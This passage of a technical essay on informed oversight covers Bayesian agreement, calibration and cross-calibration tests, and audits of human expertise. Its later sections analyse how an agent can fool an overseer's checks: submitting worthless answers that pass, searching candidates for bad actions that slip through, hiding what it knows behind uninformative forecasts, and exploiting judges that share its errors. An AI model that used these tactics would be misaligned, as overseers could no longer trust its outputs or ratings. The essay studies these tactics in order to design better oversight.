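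Outside simple settings like coin tossing, even weak merging requires starting beliefs that have something substantial in common. Miller and Sanchirico (1997), in *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, show that two priors picked at random, in a precise sense, have zero probability of merging even weakly. They conclude that a theory of learning must place substantive restrictions on people's starting beliefs.

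### An observer who has left out the truth

Suppose the engineer and the contractor still allow only 50% and 60%, but the coin really lands heads 70% of the time. If 70 of the first 100 tosses are heads, the odds in favor of the 60% coin increase by a factor of

(0.6/0.5)^70 × (0.4/0.5)^30 ≈ 430.

Both people soon become almost certain of 60%, and their forecast for heads stays at 0.6 forever. They attribute the extra heads to luck, however unlikely that becomes. The total divergence now grows by 0.02 with every toss. Their forecasts still merge with each other, so agreement between an overseer and an agent after a long shared record does not show that either of them is right.

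An outsider could catch this error by betting at their odds as if the chance of heads were 70%. Each toss would multiply the outsider's money by 7/6 on heads and by 3/4 on tails, so after 1,000 tosses with 700 heads, one dollar would become about $2.4 billion. *Convergence of opinions* (Vovk, 2023) bases a version of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem on tests of this kind. In this version, either two forecasters' predictions converge or the data will discredit at least one of them, and both can happen at once, as with the coin.

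A broader set of hypotheses also prevents the error. In 1978 Ray Solomonoff showed that a universal predictor, which gives some weight to every process a computer could simulate, almost surely comes to forecast the next observation correctly for any such process. No computer can calculate that predictor's probabilities exactly, so researchers have recently studied what observers can achieve when their own probabilities are computable.

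Zaffora Blando's answer uses *algorithmic randomness*. A data stream is random for an observer if it passes every statistical test of a certain kind that a computer program could specify, such as a test of whether it has the long-run frequency the observer expects. If every stream that is random for one computable observer is also random for another, absolute continuity follows, so the second observer's forecasts merge with the first's. This holds for several standard definitions of randomness, including Martin-Löf's and Schnorr's.

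Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, identify the individual streams on which weak merging occurs. They compare one observer with every computable rival for whom the expected total divergence is bounded. A stream is Martin-Löf random for the observer exactly when the step-by-step divergences from each of these rivals have a finite sum along that stream. The bound requires the observer and the rival to share some basic assumptions about how the data arise. A computable observer with a smooth prior over biases does not meet it when compared with the true coin, because the expected total divergence grows without limit.

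"Computable" is also a loose restriction, because it puts no limit on how long the calculation takes. In the companion paper *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, Huttegger and colleagues defend computable probability as a more realistic model of a reasoner than unrestricted probability. It is still far from a realistic model of an engineer with limited time.

### Values that nobody observes

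All of these results concern events that the data eventually settle. The value of an action need not be one of them.

Suppose the county is considering a new coating for its steel. The coating either protects the steel, which is worth 10, or seals in moisture so that the steel rusts underneath, which is worth −20. The engineer thinks the coating protects with probability 0.9, and the contractor thinks so with probability 0.2. The painted surface looks the same in both cases, so every inspection result is equally likely under the two hypotheses and has a likelihood ratio of 1. After ten thousand inspections, the engineer's odds are still 9 to 1 in favor and the contractor's are still 4 to 1 against.

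The Blackwell–Dubins theorem still holds here, because it guarantees only agreement about what inspections will show, and the two people agree perfectly about that. But she rates the coating at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, while he values it at −14. His belief about the rust does not affect the rating he expects, because the hybrid prior takes the value of the action from her. This is what the county wants if she is right, but if she is wrong, he will go on proposing the coating, and no data will correct her part of the hybrid prior as they correct his.

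A similar case could arise if the engineer and the contractor disagreed about how often the footbridge survey is right. If half of all sites have good ground, and the survey errs equally often on good and bad ground, half of all surveys will report good ground, however accurate they are. Counting readings therefore cannot settle the dispute, and someone has to find out what the ground was actually like at some of the sites.

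Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that even a slight doubt about what evidence means can cause lasting disagreement. In the standard model, everyone knows how often each signal occurs in each state, and the long-run frequency of signals reveals the state. They instead let each person be slightly unsure of those frequencies. After endless data, a person's odds on state A against state B are

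prior odds × (density of the observed frequency under A / density of the observed frequency under B),

where the densities describe what that person initially expected the frequency to be in each state.

We can put numbers on their main example. An engineer and a contractor repeatedly test one site, and each test reads good or bad. The engineer's prior probability that the ground is good is 1/3, and the contractor's is 2/3. The engineer is 99.9% sure that the test is right between 79.5% and 80.5% of the time, while the contractor is equally sure that it is right between 81.5% and 82.5% of the time. Each assigns the remaining 0.1% to the possibility that the test is uninformative.

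Suppose that 80% of readings are good in the long run. The engineer becomes nearly certain that the ground is good. The contractor had expected 82% on good ground or 18% on bad, so he decides that the test is worthless and returns to his prior of 2/3. If the figure is 82% instead, he becomes nearly certain that the ground is good and she returns to her prior of 1/3. If it falls outside both of their ranges, each returns to their own prior. The gap between their beliefs is therefore never smaller than about 1/3. Before testing begins, each is nearly certain that they will learn the truth and that the other will not.

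The disagreement takes a long time to appear. After 100 readings, 80 of them good, neither person can distinguish 80% from 82%, and both are almost certain that the ground is good. By 100,000 readings, still 80% good, the contractor's belief is back at 2/3. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this pattern is typical. If the initial doubts are small enough, beliefs stay close for a long middle period before fine details of the data drive them apart. An overseer who checks for agreement only during that period could wrongly conclude that the agreement will last.

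They also prove that every version of the standard model is fragile in this way under some kind of arbitrarily small doubt. Agreement can fail if the doubts have thick tails, meaning that large departures from the expected frequency are unlikely but not extremely so. It survives if the tails are thin, like those of a normal distribution. Their example of a search for nuclear weapons makes the contractor's return to his prior seem reasonable. Radioactive residue at three sites in a country suggests a secret program, but residue at every site suggests a faulty instrument.

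### Data that only one party sees

The first assumption of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem is that both people see the same data. This assumption fails on every job, because the contractor climbs under the deck and sees things the other person doesn't.

Suppose he and the engineer have worked on 10,000 bridges and later learned which ones had cracks. They now agree about how common cracks are and how often the gauge gives an alarm. The long record has removed every difference between their priors, but at the next bridge she can't learn from it about a bearing that only he has seen.

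Repetition does help when the private evidence concerns one fixed fact. Acemoglu and colleagues mention a study in which Martin Cripps and co-authors consider two people who share a prior and receive correlated private signals about the same unchanging state. If each signal has a finite number of possible values and each person eventually learns the state, the state also becomes approximately common knowledge between them. In most oversight, however, the state is new each time, because each proposal concerns a different bridge. The remaining gap must then close through communication, which is discussed in a later section.

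An agent may also never see how the overseer would have rated an action it didn't take. Acemoglu and colleagues note a similar problem in repeated games, where players can indefinitely hold different beliefs about situations that never arise in play. If the contractor wrongly believes the engineer will mark down every patch, he never proposes one and never learns he is wrong. Data correct the agent's part of the hybrid prior only for actions the agent sometimes tries.

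### What each party expects new evidence to do

Suppose the county could cut into the steel to test whether the coating protects it, and the test is right 80% of the time. On average, neither person can expect the result to change their own belief, but each can expect it to change the other's.

The engineer thinks the coating protects with probability 0.9, so she expects a favorable result with probability 0.74. A favorable result would raise the contractor's belief from 0.2 to 0.5, and an unfavorable one would lower it to 0.06. On average, she expects his belief to rise to about 0.39. By the same calculation, he expects hers to fall from 0.9 to about 0.78.

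| Accuracy of the test | Where she expects his belief to end up | Where he expects hers to end up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (uninformative) | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| 95% | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.20 |

*Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) proves that this pattern is general. Each party expects more informative evidence, in Blackwell's sense, to bring the other's average estimate closer to the party's own prior estimate. The result always holds when there are only two states. With more states, it requires that higher signals point consistently to higher states and that one party's prior lean consistently higher than the other's. Under these conditions, both parties also expect better evidence to reduce the difference between their average estimates, although each expects the other's estimate to move more.

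Expected disagreement can still rise on a different measure. In an example adapted from QuantEcon, a joint has between one and five loose bolts. The contractor thinks all five numbers are equally likely. The engineer rules out a single loose bolt, gives two, three and four a probability of 0.2 each, and gives five 0.4. An inspection will show only whether there are more than two. The gap between their average estimates is 0.8 bolts, and the engineer expects the inspection to reduce it to 0.3. But she expects the largest difference in their probabilities for any event to rise from 0.20 to 0.23. An overseer who needs only an average estimate can expect such an inspection to bring the agent's estimate closer to their own, but it may not do the same for the probability of a particular failure.

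Kartik and colleagues apply their theorem to people who share a prior but have different private information, as an overseer and an agent may. In one application, an agent who knows the quality of its own work can pay for a public test. In equilibrium, only agents above some level of quality take the test, so the market assumes that anyone who takes it is roughly average for that group. An agent who only just belongs to the group knows that its work is below that average, so it expects the test to lower the market's estimate. It expects a more accurate test to lower the estimate further, so fewer agents take one. Making optional inspections more accurate can therefore reduce the number of contractors who ask for one.

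The result differs when the overseer gets the evidence without the agent's consent. In a second application, an agent can exaggerate its quality at a cost. When the overseer has better independent evidence, the agent expects that evidence to do more to undo any false impression, so it spends less creating one.

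## Calibration relative to another forecaster

A county that keeps good records can use them to check part of the no-change condition. For each past site, it needs the engineer's estimate, the contractor's estimate, and the actual ground conditions.

The most common check leaves out the contractor and tests only whether the engineer is *calibrated*, meaning that among the cases to which she gives probability p, the event happens in a share p. Suppose she gives 1,000 sites a 90% chance of good ground in version B of the footbridge example, where the contractor has dug a test hole. If the ground is good at 900 of them, she is perfectly calibrated. She is equally well calibrated in version A, where he has only a clerk's copy of her survey. Sorting the sites by the contractor's report shows the difference between the two versions.

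| Sites the engineer puts at 90% | Good ground when his report is good | Good ground when his report is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Version A (clerk's copy) | 675 of 750 (90%) | 225 of 250 (90%) |
| Version B (test hole) | 630 of 660 (95.5%) | 270 of 340 (79.4%) |

In version B she is too cautious on 660 sites and too confident on 340, and the contractor knows which are which.

Calibration can show even less than this. If half of all sites have good ground, an engineer who never reads the survey and gives every site a 50% chance of good ground is also calibrated.

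### Sorting by both forecasts

*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes a test that considers all the forecasters' predictions together. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, and before each outcome every forecaster names an interval for the event's probability. The test then groups the cases by the combination of intervals named. A forecaster is *cross-calibrated* if, for every combination that keeps recurring, the event's long-run frequency in those cases lies in the interval that forecaster named.

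Suppose one economist puts the chance of a rise in unemployment at 40% whenever another puts it at 30%. Unemployment cannot rise in both 40% and 30% of those periods, so if the disagreement keeps recurring, at least one economist is not calibrated relative to the other. In version B, with narrow enough intervals, neither party is calibrated relative to the other, because the ground is good 95.5% of the time when the engineer says 90% and the contractor says 70%.

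For events that either happen or don't, Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, show that the idea reduces to one equation. If p is the overseer's forecast and q the agent's, the overseer is cross-calibrated when

P(event | p, q) = p.

Someone who has heard both forecasts should therefore believe the overseer's. This is Christiano's equation for epistemic dominance, restricted to one event and two forecasts, with observed frequencies in place of a judge's expectations. Strähl and Ziegel also prove that a forecaster who is cross-calibrated relative to a group is cross-calibrated relative to each member.

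The equation is weaker than the no-change condition because it conditions only on the agent's forecast, not on everything the agent has seen. For example, the contractor who knows when the strain gauge is stuck puts the chance of a crack at 20% every day, so sorting by his forecast changes nothing, and the engineer passes. But the gauge is quiet on 680 of 1,000 bridges, and it is stuck on 100 of those. Twenty of those 100 bridges have a crack, compared with 20 of the other 580. The county would find this pattern if it also asked the contractor each day what score he expected the engineer to give, because his answer would be different on days when the gauge is stuck.

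Testing for cross-calibration also takes far more data than testing for calibration. Strähl and Ziegel simulated a forecaster who knew the true chance of each event and a rival who knew only part of what determined it. Each forecaster's forecasts were grouped into five intervals, giving 25 combinations, some of them very rare. The well-informed forecaster should pass, but she passed in only 11% of runs with 10,000 cases, 33% with 100,000 and 85% with a million. The test was so strict that a few unlucky outcomes in a rare combination could make her fail.

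A test that allows for chance needs much less. Suppose the engineer put 100 of the county's sites at 90%, and 34 of them have a bad test hole result. Her forecast implies about 30.6 good sites among the 34, but the typical count is 27, about two standard deviations lower, which is enough to raise suspicion. With 1,000 sites, the gap grows to more than six standard deviations.

### Ranking calibrated forecasters

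*On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) compares weather forecasters who are all calibrated. The lowest-ranked forecaster announces the long-run frequency of rain every day, and the highest-ranked says 0 or 1 and is always right. Forecaster A is "at least as refined" as forecaster B if garbling A's forecasts could produce forecasts with the same statistical properties as B's. For calibrated forecasters, this is equivalent to Blackwell dominance, and it does not require A to observe everything B observes.

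If both forecasters are known to be calibrated, the overseer can rank them without seeing any outcomes. For a given threshold, a forecaster's average shortfall is the average amount by which their forecasts fall below it, counting zero for any forecast above it. A ranks at least as high as B when A's average shortfall is at least as large as B's at every threshold. In the footbridge example, the engineer says 0.9 or 0.1 equally often, and the contractor says 0.7 or 0.3 equally often. At a threshold of 0.5, her average shortfall is 0.2 and his is 0.1. Hers is at least as large as his at every other threshold, so she ranks higher.

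*Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) notes two limits of this order: it leaves some pairs of forecasters unranked, and it does not measure how much better one is than another. A proper scoring rule overcomes both, though different rules can rank the same pair differently. DeGroot and Fienberg prove that any such score splits into a part for calibration and a part for informativeness. For squared error, with cases sorted by forecast, the split is

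average squared error = average of (frequency − forecast)² + average of frequency × (1 − frequency).

The engineer's error is 0 + 0.09. If she treated the survey as infallible and said 100% or 0%, her error would be 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. She would no longer be calibrated but would still be far more accurate than the contractor, whose error is 0.21.

The same split works when we sort by both forecasts. In version B, the engineer's 0.09 splits into 0.0058 + 0.0842. The first part is the error she could remove by learning the contractor's report, and it is zero in version A. A county can therefore use this part to measure how far she is from cross-calibration.

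DeGroot and Fienberg also show that A's forecast is sufficient for the pair of forecasts only if the frequency of rain given both forecasts equals the frequency given A's alone. If A is calibrated, this condition is cross-calibration. A high rank does not guarantee it, because the ranking does not depend on how the two sets of forecasts correspond case by case.

*A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion* (DeGroot, 1987) gives an extreme example of two weather forecasters who only give probabilities of 25% or 75%. Their forecasts and the weather over 16 typical days are as follows.

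| | B says 25% | B says 75% |
|---|---|---|
| A says 25% | 9 days, never rain | 3 days, always rain |
| A says 75% | 3 days, always rain | 1 day, never rain |

Forecasters A and B are both calibrated. A says 25% on 12 days and it rains on 3 of them, and A says 75% on 4 days and it rains on 3 of those. B has the same record, so the ranking places them equally. Yet anyone who hears both forecasts knows for certain whether it will rain, because it rains exactly when the forecasts differ. On the one day when both say 75%, it stays dry, so a listener who treated their agreement as confirmation would be badly wrong.

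### Passing a test without knowing anything

A forecaster who only wants to pass a calibration test can do so without knowing anything about the subject. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster who randomizes can become calibrated on any sequence of outcomes.

The forecaster has to randomize. If the forecasts were predictable, an opponent could make them badly miscalibrated by making it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise.

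Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, prove a version of the theorem by treating forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather. The forecaster may announce only 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1, and loses the average squared gap between forecasts and frequencies. If the opponent must reveal its random method in advance, the forecaster can calculate the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest permitted value, which keeps the expected loss below 1/k over a long enough period. By the minimax theorem, moving first puts neither side at a disadvantage if both can randomize. So the forecaster has a random method that achieves the same bound against every sequence of weather, without knowing how the opponent chose it.

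A tester can be more demanding by checking the forecasts only on selected days. Suppose the weather repeats two dry days and two wet ones forever. A forecast of 50% every day is calibrated, and it stays calibrated if the tester looks only at odd days or only at even days. It fails if the tester looks at days that follow two dry ones, because it always rains then. Foster and Vohra call such selections *checking rules*. They report a theorem of Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra that an ignorant forecaster can pass any countable list of checking rules at once, including the list of all rules that a computer program could carry out. Passing all of the uncountably many possible rules would amount to merging with the truth, which guarantees that future forecasts will be right. Calibration guarantees only that past forecasts will look right in hindsight.

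Alvaro Sandroni found that the problem extends well beyond calibration. If a test reaches a verdict after a finite number of periods and, with probability at least 1 − ε, passes a forecaster who knows the true chances, then some ignorant forecaster can pass it with the same probability, whatever happens. Keeping the test secret does not help, because an unknown test is equivalent to a random mixture of known tests, which the theorem also covers.

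Some knowledge of the subject helps a tester distinguish informed forecasters from uninformed ones. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) shows that a tester with a suitable prior can do this with high probability according to that prior. However, the test rejects informed forecasters on processes where the tester would quickly have learned the true chances alone.

### Adding a second forecaster

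An ignorant forecaster does much worse when tested alongside someone who knows the true chances. Feinberg and Stewart prove that the informed forecaster passes the cross-calibration test with probability 1, whatever the others do, while an ignorant one fails with probability 1 for all but a topologically small set of possible processes. Two forecasters can both pass only if their forecasts are identical or adjacent in all but finitely many periods. To pass, the ignorant forecaster would therefore have to stay that close to the true chances almost all the time, and any given strategy can do this for only a small set of processes.

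In *Comparative testing of experts* (2008), Al-Najjar and Weinstein independently reached a similar conclusion with a different test. They multiply the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what happened and choose the forecaster with the larger product. As Feinberg and Stewart describe the result, an ignorant forecaster is unlikely to win without coming close to the truth in all but a fixed number of periods. Feinberg and Stewart's own test takes a finite time, but that time may have no such fixed bound.

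Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that a second forecaster makes such a difference because, with only one, a lottery over possible processes is itself just another process. An ignorant forecaster can announce the odds it implies and pass the test. A second forecaster who knows which process the lottery picked will give different odds, which exposes the ignorant forecaster.

If neither forecaster knows the true chances, choosing the larger product only identifies the better of two bad forecasters. Feinberg and Stewart's test can still reject ignorant forecasters in that case. In a stricter version, two ignorant forecasters have no chance of passing together except on a small set of outcome sequences. But the stricter version also rejects some informed forecasters, and the result holds only if the ignorant ones cannot coordinate their random choices. Otherwise, they can act as one forecaster and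 pass together.

The two tests measure different things about an overseer. In version B, comparing products favors the engineer by a factor of about 1.33 per site, so after 20 sites the odds in her favor are typically about 300 to 1, which correctly identifies her as the better forecaster. She fails cross-calibration, however, because she still has something to learn from the contractor.

Her failure does not contradict Feinberg and Stewart's guarantee. In their model, the other forecasters see only past outcomes and past forecasts, so nobody has private evidence about the next outcome. Here the contractor has such evidence because he has dug a hole at the next site. An engineer who passes against him has shown both that she knows the general odds and that his forecasts contain nothing that would improve hers.

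### Looking for patterns in a stated class

The contractor's forecast is one way to group the engineer's cases, and computer scientists have extended the idea to whole classes of groups. A predictor is *multicalibrated* for a class of groups if it is calibrated, up to a small error, within every group in the class that is not too small. Suppose the class contains "clay sites", "sites near the river" and "sites surveyed in winter". When the engineer gives an event a 90% chance, it must then happen about 90% of the time within each of these groups, even though they overlap.

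*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) uses a closely related idea. It divides the cases into subsets within which no predictor in a chosen class has significant further power to predict the outcome. In its illustration, the predictors are straight lines drawn through a plot of the cases, and no line usefully separates positive from negative outcomes within a subset, though more complicated patterns may remain. A computer can find such a division efficiently for many natural classes of predictors.

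*Outcome indistinguishability* expresses the demand as a guessing game. For each site, someone either reports the real outcome or invents one by tossing a coin weighted with the engineer's probability. A test takes as input the site, the outcome and perhaps her forecast. Her forecasts are indistinguishable from the truth for a given class of tests if no test in the class gives a positive result noticeably more often for one kind of outcome than for the other.

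For example, one test might flag a site when the contractor's report is bad and the ground is good. Of the 1,000 sites at 90% in version B, it flags 270 when given the real outcomes and about 306 when given invented ones. The difference of 3.6 percentage points shows that her forecasts miss something. A test that uses only her survey would find no difference.

How much a multicalibration test shows therefore depends on the class of groups it covers. An overseer can be multicalibrated for every group that her own information defines and still fail the no-change condition. For oversight, the class has to include the patterns that the agent can recognize and use.

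### Physicians and a risk score

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) tested whether emergency physicians know something that a standard risk score, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, leaves out. The score combines nine patient characteristics, such as pulse and hemoglobin. The paper used records of 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, seen at three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. It treated a decision to hospitalize as a prediction that the patient would need an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or come back within 30 days of discharge. About 42% of patients had one of these outcomes.

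On accuracy alone, the score looked better.

| Who is hospitalized | Share hospitalized | Correct decisions | Adverse outcomes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Patients scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Patients scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

To test whether the physicians nevertheless knew more, Alur and colleagues paired patients who were as similar as possible on the nine characteristics, then swapped the physicians' decisions within randomly chosen pairs. If the physicians used only those characteristics, swapping the decisions for two patients who matched on all nine should be as likely to improve accuracy as to reduce it.

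Swapping the two decisions within a pair would have added errors in 66 of the 1,808 pairs and removed them in 4. In the remaining pairs, the two decisions or the two outcomes were the same, so a swap made no difference. In 1,000 random reshufflings, the swapped decisions never did as well as the real ones. Some of the 1,808 pairs did not match exactly, but among 1,000 pairs that did, a swap would have added errors in 42 and removed them in 2.

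No algorithm that uses only those nine characteristics can capture what the physicians know. They may be considering, for example, whether a patient takes blood thinners, which the score does not include. A hospital that graded its physicians by the score would therefore sometimes penalize them for correct decisions. Like the engineer in version B, the score has a better overall record but lacks some useful information.

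The study's test assumes that a decision doesn't affect the outcome it is supposed to predict, but admission to hospital could make a procedure more likely. A separate specialist usually decides on the procedure at these hospitals, which reduces the problem. The method also needs close matches, which become rare when there are many characteristics to match on.

Alur and colleagues point out that one can match patients on an algorithm's prediction instead of on their characteristics. If the algorithm is calibrated, the procedure then tests whether the algorithm is cross-calibrated relative to the physician.

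A follow-up by Alur and co-authors, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), combines the test with multicalibration. It divides cases into subsets whose members no algorithm in a chosen class can usefully tell apart, then measures the covariance between the human's forecast and the outcome within each subset. A large enough covariance shows that no algorithm in the class can fully explain what the human knows. Among the sites at 90%, if a good report or good ground counts as 1 and a bad one as 0, the covariance is zero for the clerk's copy and 0.63 − 0.9 × 0.66 = 0.036 for the test hole. People can then use the human's forecast in the subsets where it helps.

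### When extra knowledge changes a decision

An expert can add information that isn't worth having. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo and co-authors, 2025) measures how much added information is worth to people who work with AI models. An earlier paper on the same approach, *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), treats the human's actual decisions as a signal and calculates how much better a perfectly rational decision-maker could do by also seeing a further signal. The 2025 paper calculates this both on average and for individual cases. It found that AI models with more of this valuable information gave human-AI teams a larger improvement over people working alone.

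The figure is an upper bound, since people may not use the new information well. According to the earlier paper, the method also accounts only for overlap between recorded signals. If nobody had filed the clerk's copy, the method would miss the value of the typed soil analysis, which became decisive once the engineer could compare it with that copy.

In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) show how much the answers to the two questions can differ. They combined a chest X-ray classifier with five radiologists' readings for five conditions, giving 25 reader-task pairs. Adding a radiologist's reading improved the predictions' logarithmic score by an average of 0.387 nats, which means that the probability given to the correct answer rose by almost half on a geometric average.

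They then varied the rewards, which changed the confidence needed to treat a patient. For each case, they estimated the expected loss from keeping the classifier's choice after seeing the radiologist's reading. In the 10% of cases where the radiologist and classifier disagreed most, this loss was often zero.

| Probability needed to treat | Strongest disagreements with no effect on the decision |
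|---|---|
| 1/2 | 11% |
| 1/6 | 28% |
| 5/6 | 97% |

The radiologists' knowledge stayed the same throughout. At a threshold of 5/6, the classifier's estimate was rarely close enough to the threshold for a radiologist's reading to move it across.

Shah and colleagues conclude that audits should measure the effect on decisions. This is right for an overseer who only approves or blocks, but one whose payments depend on the ratings, like the engineer in version B, also has to examine the ratings' errors.

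### Judges that share an agent's mistakes

The radiology study had no independent record of who was ill. For each of the five radiologists, the majority vote of the other four was treated as the truth. If all five tend to misread the same faint shadow, the data will not show the mistake.

The same difficulty arises when one language model judges another. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) introduces a measure of how far two models' mistakes overlap, adjusted for the agreement expected by chance. The adjustment matters because accurate models often agree even if their errors are unrelated. In the footbridge example, parties who are right 90% and 70% of the time agree on 66% of sites if they err independently, as in version B. They agree on 75% with the clerk's copy, and on 60% in version C, where they never err together.

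Goel and co-authors found that model judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, which raises the risk that a judge will make the same mistakes as the model it evaluates.

A blind spot shared by the agent and the judge does not by itself violate the no-change condition, because the agent cannot deliberately exploit an error it cannot detect. But if the judge also supplies the "outcomes" for a calibration test, the test will count their shared mistakes as correct answers.

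### What the records cannot show

Some checks don't require any outcomes. Suppose the contractor is known to be calibrated. If the engineer were cross-calibrated relative to him, her forecasts on the sites he puts at 70% would average 70%. They average exactly 70% in version A but 62.8% in version B, so in version B the county can tell that she is missing something before anyone breaks ground.

The check assumes that he is calibrated, which only outcomes can establish. She can also pass it while missing everything that matters, as in the two-coin example, where both parties always say 50%. If we never observe the outcomes, as with the coating that may be rusting the steel underneath, we can't tell from the forecasts who is right. We may also have outcomes only for actions somebody chose to take, and those may differ from the actions an agent would choose to exploit the overseer's ratings.

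An agent can also keep what it knows out of the file. Mahran (2026) proves in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that a test that observes only behavior can show that an agent can tell two situations apart, but cannot show that it can't unless the agent cooperates. An agent that cannot tell them apart has to respond to both in the same way, so different responses show that it can. But an agent that can tell them apart may still choose to respond as if it couldn't.

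Suppose the contractor digs his test hole and then tells the county that every site is 50% likely to be good. Sorting by his forecast now leaves all 1,000 sites in one group, and the engineer passes. The county can't tell from his proposals that he knows more either, because with the safe design worth 0.65, he proposes deep piles whether the test result is good or bad. The county loses an average of 0.025 per site compared with what he could have achieved by acting on the test result.

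## What the agent learns by thinking and by searching

So far, the contractor has mostly known more than the engineer because he saw something she didn't, such as the bearing or a test hole. He can also learn things she doesn't know by calculating. Suppose they both have the same survey files and software. The contractor spends a week simulating designs for the footbridge and finds one that meets every item on the engineer's checklist but sways dangerously if people walk across it at a particular pace. He has learned nothing new about the site, and the engineer could run the same simulation, but she doesn't know which pace to try.

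She may even have run a thousand times as many simulations as he has. That would help her evaluate a design drawn at random, but he chose this one because of what his own simulations showed, so his few results can matter more than all of hers in evaluating it.

Read literally, the no-change condition does not account for this advantage. In ordinary probability theory, someone who knows a set of facts also knows everything that follows from them. The engineer already has all the inputs to the contractor's simulation, so its result could not change an ideal reasoner's estimate. The condition would therefore hold whatever the contractor had calculated, even though the result would change a real engineer's estimate a great deal.

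### A table too long to read

Christiano's 2016 post on informed oversight avoids this problem with an *oracle*, a source of facts that can be consulted only one question at a time. Both parties can make a limited number of queries, and the agent can build an answer that passes the overseer's check but has no value. Querying the oracle is a kind of observation, so ordinary probability applies again. O and S now stand for the entries each party has looked up.

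For example, suppose the oracle is a table with 10^100 lines, each containing a random 200-digit number. The agent must submit a 200-digit number, which is worth 0 if it appears in the table and 1 if it doesn't. Almost all of the 10^200 possible numbers are absent from the table. The agent looks up one line and submits the number he finds there. The overseer looks up a million lines, which gives her a 1 in 10^94 chance of checking his line. She finds no match and rates the submission at almost exactly 1, although it is worth 0.

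She has read a million times as much of the table as he has. If he had made up a number without consulting the table, learning what he had read would almost certainly not have changed her estimate. But he based his answer on the one line he had read, and learning which line that was would change her estimate from 1 to 0.

An agent who cares only about his rating neither gains nor loses anything from this trick, because a number he made up would also score 1. If the worthless answer is slightly easier to produce, or serves some other purpose of his, he has a reason to submit it.

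We can also reverse the values, so that only numbers in the table are worth anything. The overseer would then rate the agent's submission at almost 0, although the agent knows it is worth 1. jessicat's example of a one-way function has the same structure, with a mathematical function in place of the table. The main difference is that we can prove the overseer's difficulty in the oracle model by counting lines, whereas nobody has proved that any particular function is hard to run backwards.

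### When a short proof would settle the matter

The overseer can demand proof when an honest agent could easily supply it, such as the full grid behind a partial Sudoku or the input behind a 111 string. Suppose the Sudoku has a million solutions, only one of which contains the agent's piece. An overseer who finds 1,000 solutions at random has a one in 1,000 chance of finding the right one, but if the agent gives her the full grid, she only has to check nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. She can therefore refuse to reward any piece that comes without a full grid, without disadvantaging an honest agent.

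jessicat also gives a one-way function example in which the valuable strings are those that do *not* come from a short input beginning with 111. An honest agent would produce one by tossing coins. Afterwards he cannot prove that he did so, because a string from a forbidden input looks just as random. The only short proof available is the forbidden input itself, which shows that a string is bad. The overseer could reward the agent for generating the string in some provably random way, but jessicat doubts that this would help with problems that differ much from this one.

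Plagiarism is one-sided in the same way. Suppose a library holds a million novels. The judge has read 100,000 of them, and the agent has read 1,000, chosen without regard to the judge's reading. About 900 of the agent's books are new to the judge. If the agent copies one of its books at random, the judge will fail to recognize it about nine times in ten, despite having read a hundred times as much. The judge could confirm the copying if it knew the book's title, but the agent has no reason to reveal it.

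| Submission | Short proof that it is good | Short proof that it is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a Sudoku solution | The full grid | None in general |
| String that should come from an input beginning with 111 | The input | None known |
| String that should not come from such an input | None known | The input |
| Cat picture that should hide no message | None known | The message and the key to it |
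| Original novel | None | The book it copies |

The swaying footbridge is the same kind of case as the novel. A single simulation can show that the design is bad if it uses the pace that makes the bridge sway, but it can't show that a design is good. A commenter on jessicat's article expects realistic proposals to have many arguments for and against them, so the main difficulty would be finding the arguments against.

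### How searching turns a rare error into a common one

An agent that cannot build a deceptive answer may still find one by searching. Suppose half of all actions are good, and the engineer's check passes every good action and 1% of bad ones. Of 1,000 actions drawn at random, all 500 good ones pass, along with 5 of the 500 bad ones. A random action that passes is good 99% of the time, so the engineer is right to rate it at 0.99.

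Now suppose bad actions are cheaper for the contractor. He examines 100 candidates, and if he finds a bad one that would pass, he submits it. He submits a good action only if he finds none. Each candidate has a 1 in 200 chance of being both bad and able to pass, so the chance that he finds none in 100 is 0.995^100, or about 61%.

| Candidates he examines | Share of his submissions that are good |
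|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 95% |
| 100 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% |

The check is equally accurate in every row. The engineer would need a check that passes only about one bad action in 50,000 to keep 99% of submissions good when he examines 1,000 candidates. If he examines ten times as many, she needs a check ten times as strict.

The search does this damage only because the contractor can tell good actions from bad ones that pass the check. If he couldn't, he could run 1,000 candidates through the check and submit any one that passed, and it would still be good 99% of the time. The engineer's ignorance lets some bad actions pass, and searching determines how often the contractor can exploit this.

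If the engineer knows how he searches, she can lower her rating of actions that pass to 0.61, or to 0.007 if he examines 1,000 candidates. Her ratings will again be right on average, but they will not improve his behavior, because good and bad ones still get the same rating.

### Choosing the highest estimate

We can now see exactly when selection biases a rating. Write r(a) for the engineer's rating of action a, which is E[f(a) | O]. Suppose somebody reads all her ratings and picks the action with the highest one, a*. This choice depends only on O, so

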